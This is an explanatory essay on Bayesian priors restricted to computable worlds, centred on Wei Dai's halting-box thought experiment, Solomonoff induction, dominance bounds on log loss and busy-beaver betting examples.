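# AI priors that exclude uncomputable physics, multiverses or unusual resources

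## Priors, computable worlds and what it means to rule something out

A prior is the probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Evidence moves probability only among the hypotheses the prior admits, so the prior limits what the reasoner can ever believe. This matters for artificial intelligence because the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner starts from a prior that admits only worlds a computer program could generate. Such a learner might misjudge a world that no program could generate, or one much larger or richer in resources than its designers imagined, and lose something valuable as a result.

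Wei Dai, a computer engineer, illustrates the problem with a story in *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005). Aliens contact Earth and report that the laws of physics are not all computable. They offer black boxes that they say solve the halting problem, meaning that a box can correctly determine whether any given computer program would ever stop running. A box answers one question an hour. The aliens hand over a free sample and want money for the rest, and nobody may open a box to see how it works. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy. But the AI responsible for protecting Earth from interstellar fraud has a prior that contains no hypothesis under which such a box exists. It therefore assigns the aliens' claim probability zero, attributes every correct answer to luck, and forbids the sale.

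Dai thought that people would not reason like this, and that a formal theory of learning that leads to such reasoning has missed something about learning. But he ended with a question, leaving open the possibility that the human intuition is wrong.

### How evidence moves probability

The AI's stubbornness follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

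P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability the reasoner assigned to the evidence, averaged across all the hypotheses.

Suppose a more open-minded buyer gives the aliens' claim a probability of 0.001 and the remaining 0.999 to the hypothesis that the box answers yes or no by tossing a coin. The sample then gets ten questions right in a row. A working box was certain to do that and a coin had one chance in 1,024, so P(E) is 0.001 + 0.999/1,024, or about 0.00198. The claim's probability rises to 0.001 ÷ 0.00198, or about 51 per cent. Ten more correct answers raise it to 99.9 per cent.

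Now replace the one in a thousand with zero. The top line of the formula becomes 1 × 0, and it stays at zero after ten answers, or twenty, or a million. The coin keeps all the probability, however absurd its winning streak. (A full computable-world prior is less crude than this two-way contest, since it also contains programs that work out many halting questions by ordinary calculation. None of those is the hypothesis the aliens are selling.)

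The reasoner may also never notice that anything is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines updating only for evidence that had a probability above zero beforehand, so an observation with zero probability would make updating fail and could alert the reasoner. Under the prior that matters here, every finite record of observations has a probability above zero, because some program prints it. Updating therefore still works, however strange the observations are.

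Zero probabilities also arise in much more ordinary problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) discusses a reasoner who is estimating what fraction of ravens are black and spreads probability evenly over every fraction from 0 to 1. Any interval of fractions gets a probability equal to its width. A single exact value has no width, so "all ravens are black" gets zero, and even after seeing a million ravens, all of them black, the reasoner is still certain that a non-black raven exists. Assigning some probability to the exact value fixes this. If "all ravens are black" gets half the prior and the rest stays evenly spread, seeing a hundred black ravens raises its probability to about 99 per cent.

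In the raven case, the zero prior does limited damage even without the repair. "At least 99.99 per cent of ravens are black" has a prior above zero and makes almost the same predictions as the excluded hypothesis. Much of the disagreement over computable-world priors is about whether the hypotheses they include can match the predictions of an uncomputable world as closely.

### Programs, and a question no program can answer

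A program is a finite list of instructions. Something is computable if a program on an ordinary computer, with unlimited time and memory, can produce it to any desired precision. Pi is computable in this sense, even though nobody will ever have all its digits. Alan Turing made the idea exact in 1936 by describing an imaginary machine with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can carry out any fixed procedure that a person could follow. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it.

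The halting problem is easy for programs that stop, because running them eventually gives the answer. The difficulty is with programs that have not stopped yet. Some are in a repeating loop, which is easy to detect, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) note in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Others run without ever repeating themselves, such as a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Watching that program run for a century without stopping would not establish whether it would ever stop. Dai's box would determine this within an hour.

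No program can do what the box does. If there were such a program, a decider, we could use it to build another program, q. Given the text of any program p, q runs the decider to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. It then loops forever if the decider outputs yes and stops if the decider outputs no. When q is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if the decider predicts that it will stop, and stops if the decider predicts that it won't. The decider is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

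Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing, which Hamkins and Nenu consider generous. His 1936 paper contains neither the argument above nor the phrase "halting problem"; Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952 and Martin Davis supplied the name in 1958. Turing's own diagonal argument concerned programs that print endless strings of 0s and 1s:

1. Suppose a program could tell which programs go on printing digits for ever.
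2. Another program could then list all of those, in order.
3. It could take the first digit of the first string, the second digit of the second string and so on down the diagonal, flip each one, and print the result.
4. That result is an endless string which a program prints, so it belongs on the list. Yet it differs from every string on the list in at least one place.

Turing used this contradiction to prove that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to what is now called the halting problem.

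These results are about programs, and they do not show that the aliens are lying. Every program either stops or does not, so the correct answers exist. The contradiction also depends on q being an ordinary program that contains the decider, and a sealed physical box is not program text. A working box would be an instance of hypercomputation, a physical process that computes what no ordinary computer can. This may be very unlikely, but it is not self-contradictory.

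### The Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, found a way to spread probability over every computable world at once. Take a universal machine U and feed it random bits, one fair coin toss for each. Most inputs produce nothing of interest, but some are working programs. The Solomonoff prior of a string of data x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

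M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

Length is in bits, and the sum leaves out copies of a program that differ only by useless padding at the end. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate the sum. The predicted probability that the symbol a follows x is M(xa) ÷ M(x).

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand digits picked at random. Their program for the 9s is a short loop of 32 characters, or 256 bits at eight bits a character. The random digits have no pattern, so any program for them must contain the digits themselves, which take up at least about 3,322 bits. The 9s therefore get a weight of at least 2^(−256), and the random string gets roughly 2^(−3322). The ratio is about 1 followed by 923 zeros. A reasoner who thought all thousand-digit strings equally likely would have given the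 two the same probability. The exact figures depend on the choice of universal machine U, but switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a fixed amount, while the gap between patterned and patternless strings grows with their length.

Prediction uses the same arithmetic. "Print 9 for ever" is a shorter program than "print 9 a thousand times and then print 4", so after a thousand 9s nearly all of the remaining weight is on programs that print another 9.

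The restriction to computable worlds is a deliberate part of this design. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive the design from four principles. One of these, which they call computability, requires anyone who guesses how a sequence continues to do so by choosing a program. They use the same prior in AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect reward.

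Rathmanner and Hutter make a serious case for the restriction to computable worlds. They argue that every model in science consists of precise rules that one could write as a program, with a supply of random bits to account for quantum chance. In their view, the computable worlds include essentially any natural environment that anyone could conceive of. They add that including uncomputable environments in the class would change nothing, because each would have a prior of zero. This is mathematically correct, but that zero prior is what troubled Dai.

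Discussions of the Solomonoff prior often confuse two facts about it. The first is that nobody can compute the prior itself. Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print x, which in general requires solving the halting problem. The best one can do is run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when it prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but there is no way to tell how far it still has to go. The second fact is that every world the prior considers is the output of a program, which is why it excludes the aliens' box. A reasoner that used the prior exactly would therefore need the kind of device that the prior rules out. A good approximation would make the prior more usable but would still exclude uncomputable worlds, and adding those worlds would remove the exclusion without making the prior any easier to compute.

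### Zero, negligible, or never thought of

"The AI's prior excludes it" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Dai's AI assigns probability zero to what its prior excludes, and no evidence can change that. Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) adds that an agent which simply maximises expected utility on such a prior could not realise that the prior is wrong.

A probability can also be above zero but too small to affect what the reasoner does. In that case, enough evidence does help. If a buyer gives the aliens' claim a probability of 2^(−1000), each correct yes-or-no answer doubles its odds against the coin-tossing hypothesis. A thousand correct answers make the two about equally likely, which takes about six weeks at one question an hour. What counts as too small also depends on the stakes. For a buyer who goes by expected value, a box worth a million times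 its price is a fair purchase at odds of one in a million. Hypotheses on which no further evidence will ever arrive, such as some claims about other universes, are harder cases. Their tiny probabilities stay tiny, and only the size of the stakes could make them matter.

There are also hypotheses that the reasoner has never formulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not account for. Einstein worked out that his new theory of general relativity entailed the shift, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had made no new observation. Before he thought of general relativity, he had assigned it no probability at all, which is different from assigning it probability zero. Some Bayesians permit gaps of this kind, provided the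 reasoner could fill them in later without disturbing the probabilities already in place. The reasoner must therefore keep some probability in reserve, because none is left for a new hypothesis if the existing ones already add up to 100 per cent.

Rathmanner and Hutter count the absence of such gaps as a merit of the Solomonoff prior. Its class includes every computable hypothesis from the start, with a weight fixed by the length of the hypothesis's shortest program, even if nobody has thought of it yet. This completeness spares the ideal reasoner Einstein's difficulty. But an uncomputable hypothesis has no program, so its weight is zero. A person who had merely overlooked the hypothesis could add it later, whereas the ideal reasoner's zero is permanent.

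### Computable, single, ordinary

Dai's story depends on the assumption that the world is computable. An AI might also make two similar assumptions. The single-universe assumption is that nothing exists, or nothing matters to a decision, beyond the one universe the AI observes. The ordinary-resources assumption is that every agent is limited to the kinds and amounts of time, energy and computing power that familiar physics provides.

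These three assumptions are logically independent, so any one of them can fail while the other two hold. A single universe might have a constant of nature whose digits no program can generate and which no one can measure or use. That universe is uncomputable, but its resources are ordinary. A short program could generate a vast collection of universes, each with ordinary physics, so a computable world need not be a single universe. And a single, computable universe might let its inhabitants keep building ordinary computers without limit, which is far more than familiar physics seems to allow. The aliens' box violates two of the assumptions, since it is an uncomputable process that someone can use.

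The Solomonoff prior excludes uncomputable physics, but it gives some weight to computable multiverses and to computable worlds with unlimited resources. If an AI ignores those, the cause is usually its model of physics, its values, or its rule for making decisions. Dai came to treat such omissions as a practical concern. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his 2025 list of problems in AI risk that he has tried to make clearer to other people, includes the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own. An AI could assign such universes substantial probability and still ignore them when it acts.

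## How well a computable-world prior predicts an uncomputable world

A reasoner can be wrong about what lies behind its observations and still predict them well, as the raven example showed. So Dai's AI isn't necessarily a poor forecaster just because it attributes every correct answer to luck. A short proof shows that the Solomonoff prior does almost as well as any forecasting method a computer could run, on any sequence of observations from any kind of world.

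### The dominance bound

The proof scores forecasts by log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 50 per cent chance loses 1 bit, one who gave it 25 per cent loses 2 bits, and one who was certain of it loses nothing. The probability of a whole sequence x is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, so the losses at each step add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to x.

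Now take a pool of forecasters, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each a weight w, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. If forecaster i gives x the probability P_i(x), the mixture of them all gives it

P_mix(x) = w_1 × P_1(x) + w_2 × P_2(x) + w_3 × P_3(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: P_mix(x) ≥ w_i × P_i(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

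loss of the mixture on x ≤ loss of forecaster i on x + log(1/w_i).

The proof, as Sterkenburg (2026) presents it in *Solomonoff Induction*, makes no assumption about where x came from. The upper bound on the extra loss is the same whether a program or a halting oracle produced x, and it does not grow with the length of x.

In the Solomonoff prior, the pool contains every computable forecaster. (We defined the prior earlier as a sum over programs that print the data, but Hutter (2006) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the two descriptions agree up to a constant factor.) A forecaster's weight is about 2 to the minus the length of its program, so the prior's extra loss relative to that forecaster is at most about that length in bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the bound in this form. A 10,000-bit forecasting method can therefore beat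 the prior by at most about 10,000 bits in total, or a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a billion predictions. The prior can still do worse than a computable forecaster. For example, on an endless row of zeros, a program that only ever predicts zeros loses nothing, whereas the prior loses a little at the start.

Consider a coin whose chance of landing heads is a number that no program can generate. The prior gives the exact hypothesis zero weight. But Laplace's rule, a very simple forecaster, estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), and this converges on the true chance whether or not that number is computable. The prior can do worse than Laplace's rule by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the remaining error. The prior gives probability zero to the long-run frequency of heads exactly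 matching the true chance, although this is certain to happen. Yet its forecasts of the chance of heads on the next toss are wrong only a vanishing fraction of the time.

The bound limits the total loss but does not limit when the loss occurs, which is a weakness in practice. A ceiling of 10,000 bits allows many bad forecasts, any of which could be harmful.

### Competing with every computable reasoner

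Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, used this bound to defend the prior in a 2009 mailing-list discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009). Abram Demski, another AI researcher, had objected that the prior assumes a computable universe, though an uncomputable one is conceivable. Dai agreed and gave an argument, related to Berry's paradox, that every attempt at a truly universal prior must fail. Yudkowsky replied that the prior does not need to assume anything about the universe. Its purpose is to beat any computable probability distribution someone might put over the universe. If a person's reasoning about uncomputable physics is a computation, that reasoning is already in the pool.

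On this reading, the programs are ways of forecasting and need not be candidate universes. Suppose a physicist believes in halting oracles and bases her predictions on that belief. If her brain is computable, the prior includes a program that forecasts as she does, so the prior will predict nearly as well as she does. Hutter also remarks in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that assumptions about prediction strategies seem philosophically less compromising than assumptions about the environment. Sterkenburg compares this reading to an older defence of induction by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that no method is sure to succeed in every world and hoped to show that induction succeeds wherever success is possible.

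Dai conceded that a computable human could not beat the prior in a forecasting contest, but asked about a human who augments himself with uncomputable physics. Someone who privately consults the aliens' box and forecasts with its answers is no longer a computable forecaster, so the bound does not cover him. The bound applies again if the AI sees the same answers, because using an answer already received is an ordinary computation. Yudkowsky's defence therefore works only when the human and the AI have the same data. In Dai's story the AI forbids the purchase, so it would never receive most of the answers.

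Also, nobody can run the full mixture. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any computable forecaster, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. The forecaster then loses at least 1 bit at every step. But the procedure for building the sequence is a program, and a forecaster that runs it loses nothing. So no computable forecaster can keep its total loss within a fixed distance of every other computable forecaster's, and a real AI cannot have the guarantee that Yudkowsky described.

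An AI can use a smaller pool of forecasting methods, since the proof works for a pool of any size. If it mixes a thousand methods with equal weights, it will lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them, whether or not the world is computable. In practice, the pool most needs a method that makes good use of the strange thing the AI has found.

### The halting box

Suppose the AI asks the box about every program in some standard order and tries to predict each answer. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, excludes the halting sequence because, by definition, no algorithm can predict an uncomputable sequence. The prior can still come close to a perfect score.

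A program can answer all of the first 1,048,576 (2^20) questions if it is told only how many of the programs in question eventually stop. It runs them side by side until that many have stopped, then concludes that the rest never will. The count takes about 21 bits, and the number of questions takes a few more. By the dominance bound, the prior's total loss on these answers is at most about 30 bits plus the length of the fixed instructions, whereas giving every answer even odds would lose over a million bits.

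This also limits the number of wrong guesses. If the AI guesses the answer it thinks more likely and is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so it lost at least 1 bit. With fixed instructions of 1,000 bits, it would get at most about 1,030 answers wrong, or one in a thousand. Doubling the number of questions would raise that limit by about one.

The losses keep growing, however slowly. *Predictability and Randomness* (2024) proves that a universal predictor's probability for an endless sequence stays above a positive level only if the sequence is computable. The box's full list of answers is uncomputable, so its probability must fall towards zero.

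The AI in Dai's story thus does not behave much like one with the Solomonoff prior. After many correct answers, an AI with that prior would expect the next one to be correct too, because most of the remaining weight would be on programs that solve halting questions well beyond those already asked. It would also be certain that the box would not keep being right for ever. That certainty is unjustified, and is the same error as being certain that a non-black raven exists somewhere, but it does little harm to any particular forecast.

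An AI with the ideal prior would not need the box to predict anything else, such as whether a program will stop within a year when an engineer runs it. A run of any fixed length is an ordinary computation, and the prior has unlimited computing power to work out the result. A practical AI would benefit a great deal from using the box, since the box takes an hour and the run takes a year. The rule it needs, "expect the run to agree with the box", is short and computable. An AI whose pool contained that rule would come to trust the box after a modest number of successful checks, without ever considering that the box might be a true oracle.

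### The omega sheet

Now suppose that the aliens sell a sheet of paper. On it are a thousand binary digits, which they say are the first thousand bits of Chaitin's omega. Omega is the probability that a universal machine will eventually stop if coin tosses supply its program:

omega = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p that stop.

The definition uses a machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1.

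Omega encodes the answers to halting questions in as few bits as possible. Given its first n bits, one can run every program side by side and add up the weights of those that stop. Once the total reaches the number given by those n bits, no other program of n bits or fewer can stop, since its weight would push the sum above Omega. From the same n bits one can then compute a string that no program of n bits or fewer prints. Any program that prints the n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long, or it would give a shorter way to print that string. This means Omega's digits have no pattern that a program could exploit, so Omega is random in the sense of *Predictability and Randomness*, which proves that a sequence is random exactly when no effective predictor makes a lasting gain on it.

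The AI can learn to trust the sheet, because it has read the sheet and "copy the sheet" is a computable rule for predicting omega's digits. If mathematicians checked the first fifty digits and found them all correct, the AI would give the fifty-first more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

Comparing program lengths shows how fast the AI would learn. A program that prints a thousand patternless digits and then fifty unrelated ones needs about 1,050 bits. A program that prints the thousand and then repeats them from the start needs 1,000 bits plus the length of the repeat instruction. If that instruction takes 30 bits, the two kinds of program are equally long after thirty matching digits. After fifty, the repeating program is 20 bits shorter, so it gets 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight. The AI would then be almost certain that the fifty-first digit would match. Its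 total loss on checking the entire sheet would be about 30 bits, whatever digits the sheet contained.

(An ideal reasoner might not even need the sheet. If the mathematicians get their digits from a finite calculation, the prior contains programs that do the same calculation.)

The sheet is also finite, so the prior does not strictly exclude the aliens' claim about it, as it would if the sheet were endless. A fixed set of mathematical axioms settles only finitely many bits of omega, so there may be digits on the sheet that nobody ever verifies. A person could correctly believe that one of these, say the nine-hundredth, is right. But the prior assigns probabilities only to observations, so whether that digit is right does not affect the prior's score unless it affects some observation.

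The digits could still affect an observation if the aliens supplied the box as well. The procedure for extracting halting answers from omega is computable, so an AI with the sheet could predict the box's answer for any program of up to a thousand bits. If these predictions kept coming true, an AI with this prior would learn to rely on the sheet for that purpose too.

### Two devices with the same digits

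In one example, device A emits an endless sequence of binary digits that no program can predict, and device B repeats each digit before A emits the next. A computable-world prior can't reliably predict A's digits, but it should learn to predict B's, because "repeat the last digit" is a very simple rule.

The dominance bound does not prove that the prior will learn to predict B's digits. A forecaster that gives A's digits even odds and copies them for B loses 1 bit per pair, so after N pairs the prior has lost at most N bits plus a constant. But that limit applies to the total loss on both devices. If the prior does somewhat better than even odds on A, the bound allows it to make errors on B, and there may be no single computable forecaster that does equally well on A and also copies perfectly. The omega sheet avoided this difficulty because all the unpredictable digits came first. Solomonoff's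 convergence theorem would cover the case if A's digits came from fair coin tosses, because a computable distribution would then describe the whole sequence, but it does not cover arbitrary digits.

Hutter included this puzzle among his *Open Problems* in 2009. In his version, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the sequence is otherwise uncomputable. He wrote that any child would soon spot the pattern, but nobody knew whether a predictor using the Solomonoff prior would learn it. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered the question in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The answer depended on a technical detail that had not affected earlier results.

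The detail concerns programs that print some data x and then print nothing more. Because of them, M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). The unnormalised prior treats the missing part as a probability that the sequence will end. The normalised prior shares it out between the two possible digits:

M_norm(0 given x) = M(x0) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prior learns the pattern. Their theorem covers any computable rule that takes the bits so far and outputs either a prediction of the next bit or a signal that it makes no prediction. If the rule predicts infinitely often and is never wrong, the probability that the normalised prior assigns to the bits the rule predicts approaches 1, however disorderly the rest of the sequence is.

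To prove this, they take all the programs whose output breaks the rule and cut off each output at the first violation, so that each program describes one finite string and stops. As the sequence gets longer, such self-contained descriptions make up a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with the data. The ratio of the wrong digit's weight to the right digit's weight therefore approaches zero.

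The same paper constructs a sequence of doubled digits on which the unnormalised prior fails, because its probability for the copied digit does not converge to 1. The failure is limited. The prior assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, while the wrong digit's probability still shrinks to zero and the right digit's stays above a fixed positive level. The normalised and unnormalised priors therefore both end up favouring the right digit. An AI that knows it will receive another observation can use the normalised prior, which is no harder to predict with.

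So the prior does learn to rely on the twin device. The result also covers more practical cases, such as learning to label photographs that arrive in no computable order, provided the labels follow a computable rule. It does not establish how quickly the prior learns, and the paper leaves open the case of patterns that hold only with some probability.

It also leaves a gap that affects the halting box. The calculation in the million-question example relied on asking the questions in a standard order. If people choose the questions unpredictably, the AI has to predict every second item in a stream, as with the twin devices. The obvious rule is to run the program in question, but the theorem doesn't cover this rule, because if the program never stops, the rule outputs neither a prediction nor a signal that it is abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for such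 rules, and listed the question as open.

### A sequence built to make every guess wrong

In the same 2009 discussion, Dai described a contest that the prior loses badly to a trivial program that always predicts 0. A being with a hypercomputer calculates the prior's probabilities for the next binary digit and always produces the less likely one, so the prior's best guess is wrong every time. The trivial program is right whenever the prior predicts 1. This must happen infinitely often, because each prediction of 0 results in a 1, and a long enough run of 1s would lead the prior to predict 1.

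Over a million digits, guessing the same digit every time is right about 500,000 times, while the prior is never right. The prior loses at least 1 bit on every digit, so by the dominance bound no computable forecaster can have an average loss much below 1 bit per digit. The sequence must therefore contain roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, since otherwise a forecaster that gave the more common digit a higher probability would do better.

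This is compatible with the bound because counting errors ignores confidence. A forecaster that gives every digit even odds loses exactly 1 bit each time. If that forecaster has weight 2^(−20) in the prior, the prior can lose at most 20 bits more than it does. A wrong guess made at 60 per cent confidence loses 1.32 bits, 0.32 more than even odds, so the prior can make at most 62 of these. At 51 per cent the excess is 0.029 bits, and the prior can make about 686. Its probabilities must therefore approach 50 per cent. It is still wrong every time, but its total excess loss over even odds is finite. Yudkowsky predicted this behaviour in his reply to Dai. The program that always guesses 0 gains no comparable advantage in log loss, because if it were certain of each guess, its loss would be infinite at the first 1.

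In a computable world, counting errors and measuring log loss cannot give such different results. Leike explains that each wrong guess at least halves the probability the prior has given to the sequence so far, and that this probability never falls below the weight of the program generating the sequence. A 100-bit program therefore allows about 100 errors, after which every guess is right. Dai's example shows that this guarantee on errors depends on the world being computable, while the guarantee on log loss does not.

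Yudkowsky thought the contest was unfair because it requires an adversary that is strictly more intelligent than the predictor and devoted to defeating it. Randomising helps against such an adversary. An AI that tossed a coin whenever its probabilities were close to even would be right about half the time, unless the adversary could foresee the toss.

Leike notes that every predictor, not only the Solomonoff prior, has a sequence that defeats it in this way, and if the predictor is computable, an ordinary computer can produce that sequence. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) describes the same construction against the universal prior, where the resulting sequence is deterministic but uncomputable. If the prior were enlarged, the adversary would just need a stronger machine. Dai accepted that a more natural example would be more convincing, and looked for one in bets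 involving busy beaver numbers, where no one is trying to make the predictor fail.

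## When good predictions still lead to lost value

Log loss measures the accuracy of probabilities, regardless of the stakes. Suppose an event has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening and an AI puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. This error adds only about 0.0006 bits to the AI's log loss on average. Suppose the AI can also buy a ticket for 1.50 that pays 1,000 if the event happens. The ticket is worth 2 on average, but the AI values it at 1 and turns it down, giving up an average profit of 0.50. If the price and prize were a million times larger, it would give up an average of 500,000 with the same log loss.

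A good forecast gives more protection when payoffs are capped. If no bet can pay more than 1 and the AI's probabilities are off by at most 0.001, it misjudges each bet's value by at most 0.001 and loses at most 0.002 by choosing the worse of two bets. A good forecaster can still lose a lot if the stakes are enormous or small losses continue forever. It can also lose a lot if it is wrong about the consequences of choices it never makes, because its track record includes no such forecasts.

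### A bet on numbers nobody can compute

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting program of size n runs. If size means the number of rows in the rule table of a two-symbol Turing machine, BB(1) is 1, BB(2) is 6, BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(6) is too large to write out in decimal digits. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. You could run any program of size n for BB(n) steps, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would.

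Later in the 2009 discussion, Dai used these numbers to propose a bet. A person believes the next symbol will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). She cannot work out either number, but she knows the bet is worth BB(101) ÷ BB(100) on average, and she can prove that this is more than 1. Adding a row to the 100-row machine that runs longest before stopping can make it take one more step before it stops. The resulting 101-row machine runs for BB(100) + 1 steps, so BB(101) is larger than BB(100). She should therefore take the bet at any price up to 1 unit. At a price of 1,000, she would need a proof that BB(101) is over a thousand times BB(100), and Dai did not supply one.

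Dai concluded that a computable decision-maker need not limit itself to probabilities it can compute, since it can sometimes prove that one option is better without evaluating either. He admitted that no proof would be available for many pairs of options, and that he had no theory for those. Demski found it hard to see how beliefs like these would lead to action when the exact value of a bet is unknown.

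A single bet of this kind does not take the AI outside its prior. BB(100) is one particular whole number and some program prints it, so the prior includes a forecaster that gives 0 a probability of exactly 1/BB(100). To get beyond every computable forecaster, Dai needed an endless supply of busy beaver numbers. (Payoffs that keep growing this fast can also make expected values infinite, which is a separate problem.)

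### Dai's repeated game

The next day Dai described a game with only small payoffs. In each round the player bets on the next digit of a sequence that represents BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on as runs of 1s, with a 0 after each run. The first three runs have lengths 1, 6 and 107, and the fourth would outlast any physical process. A bet on 0 pays 1 unit if the digit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) units whatever the digit is.

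After the first few runs, a person who knows the rule should always bet on 1. She cannot tell when the next 0 will come, and the sure payoffs she would give up while waiting for it add up to far more than 1 unit.

An AI using the Solomonoff prior bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). Suppose it has seen the run for BB(2^n) and is now somewhere in the next one. A program that ends the run at round i needs about as many extra bits as the shortest description of i, given everything seen so far. If that description is shorter than about 100 bits, the program has enough weight to make the AI bet on 0. The AI therefore bets on 0 in rounds such as 2·BB(2^n) and 3·BB(2^n)^2 + 4. It loses all these bets, because the run ends only after BB(2^(n+1)) rounds. Once n is large, that number has no short description even given the earlier terms, so the AI bets on 1 when the 0 arrives.

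Each losing bet costs the AI a sure payoff of 2^(−100). There are fewer than 2^100 descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so in each run the AI falls behind the person by at most about

2^100 × 2^(−100) = 1 unit,

give or take a factor that depends on the choice of universal machine. A larger sure payoff would not change this. If it were 2^(−10), the AI would bet on 0 only at places with descriptions shorter than about 10 bits, and there are fewer than 1,024 of those.

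The AI makes at least one losing bet in every later run and the runs never end, so its total loss has no upper limit. But to fall ten units behind, it would have to play about ten runs, and the tenth alone lasts BB(512) rounds. By then the person would have won at least BB(512) ÷ 2^100 units, so the AI's shortfall would be a vanishingly small share of those winnings.

Yudkowsky asked whether only adversarial superintelligences could produce an endless series of bad bets, or whether there was "some more natural case". Dai's game is more natural in that it has no adversary, since the sequence is fixed in advance. But no one could play it long enough to lose anything noticeable. Yudkowsky also wrote, in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), that even a civilisation with infinite space and time would surely never agree on the value of BB(100). He guessed that it might get as far as BB(15) or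 BB(20).

Dai anticipated the complaint that the losses come too rarely and suggested a slower-growing sequence. Each term is the smallest number whose shortest description, given the earlier terms, is longer than 100 bits, which keeps successive terms within about 2^101 of each other. Losses become far more frequent, though 2^101 rounds would still take about 80 trillion years at a billion rounds a second. Every number the AI passes on the way to the next term has a short description, so it keeps betting on 0 and gives up just as the 0 arrives. A sequence defined by numbers that are hard for the predictor to describe has much the same effect as an adversary. Dai's examples therefore show that limiting log loss does not limit lost payoffs, but they do not include a natural case in which the loss is large.

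### Buying the box

A large loss is more likely with the halting box. Suppose the box costs 2,000 units and its owner has 10,000 questions for it, which would take about fourteen months at one an hour. Acting on an answer gains 1 unit if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Without the box, the AI can do no better than a coin toss, so it breaks even. With a working box, it would earn 10,000 units, or 8,000 after paying for the box.

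Suppose the AI's prior assigns a total probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million, to computable hypotheses under which the box answers all 10,000 questions correctly, and the rest to the hypothesis that the box tosses coins. The open-minded buyer from earlier starts at one in a thousand. As before, each correct answer doubles the odds that the box works. The table shows the box's average value to each buyer before subtracting the price.

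| Correct answers in free trials | Worth to the open-minded buyer | Worth to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 5,062 | 10 |
| 20 | 9,990 | 5,000 |

The open-minded buyer is ready to pay 2,000 after eight correct answers, and the AI is ready after nineteen. So if trials are free, the narrower prior delays the AI by eleven hours.

Without trials, the AI refuses the offer and misses a profit of 8,000 if the box works. The open-minded buyer also refuses. It gives the box a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, compared with the AI's one in a million, but that still makes the offer worth only 10, much less than the price of 2,000. The two buyers behave differently only when the stakes are higher. If each answer were worth 1,000 units, a working box would be worth ten million. The open-minded buyer would then value the offer at 10,000 and accept it, while the AI would value it at about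 10 and refuse.

Dai's aliens provided a free sample, so an AI that reasoned this way would have bought more boxes. In a 2005 reply to Dai, the programmer Hal Finney asked how well anyone could test such a box. He considered the possibility that the aliens had found an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A box containing an ordinary computer might then pass many tests that people expected only an oracle to pass. For most purposes the buyer would not care, since correct answers are equally useful whatever their source. The risk is that the box is right about everything people can check and wrong about the rest. Yudkowsky similarly argued in *Complexity and Intelligence* that if a light in the sky flashed answers to halting questions, nobody could tell that the answers were true just by watching it.

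Evidence may also come too slowly. In *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, the buyers of the omega sheet quickly verify the first few digits, but only a few more over the next couple of generations. An AI that needed nineteen correct digits before paying might have to wait for centuries, and the aliens might not keep the offer open that long.

A mistaken belief about the box therefore does serious damage only if the AI must give up a lot or make an irreversible choice before it can get the evidence that would correct the belief. If the offer stays open and trials use few resources, the AI loses little by refusing today.

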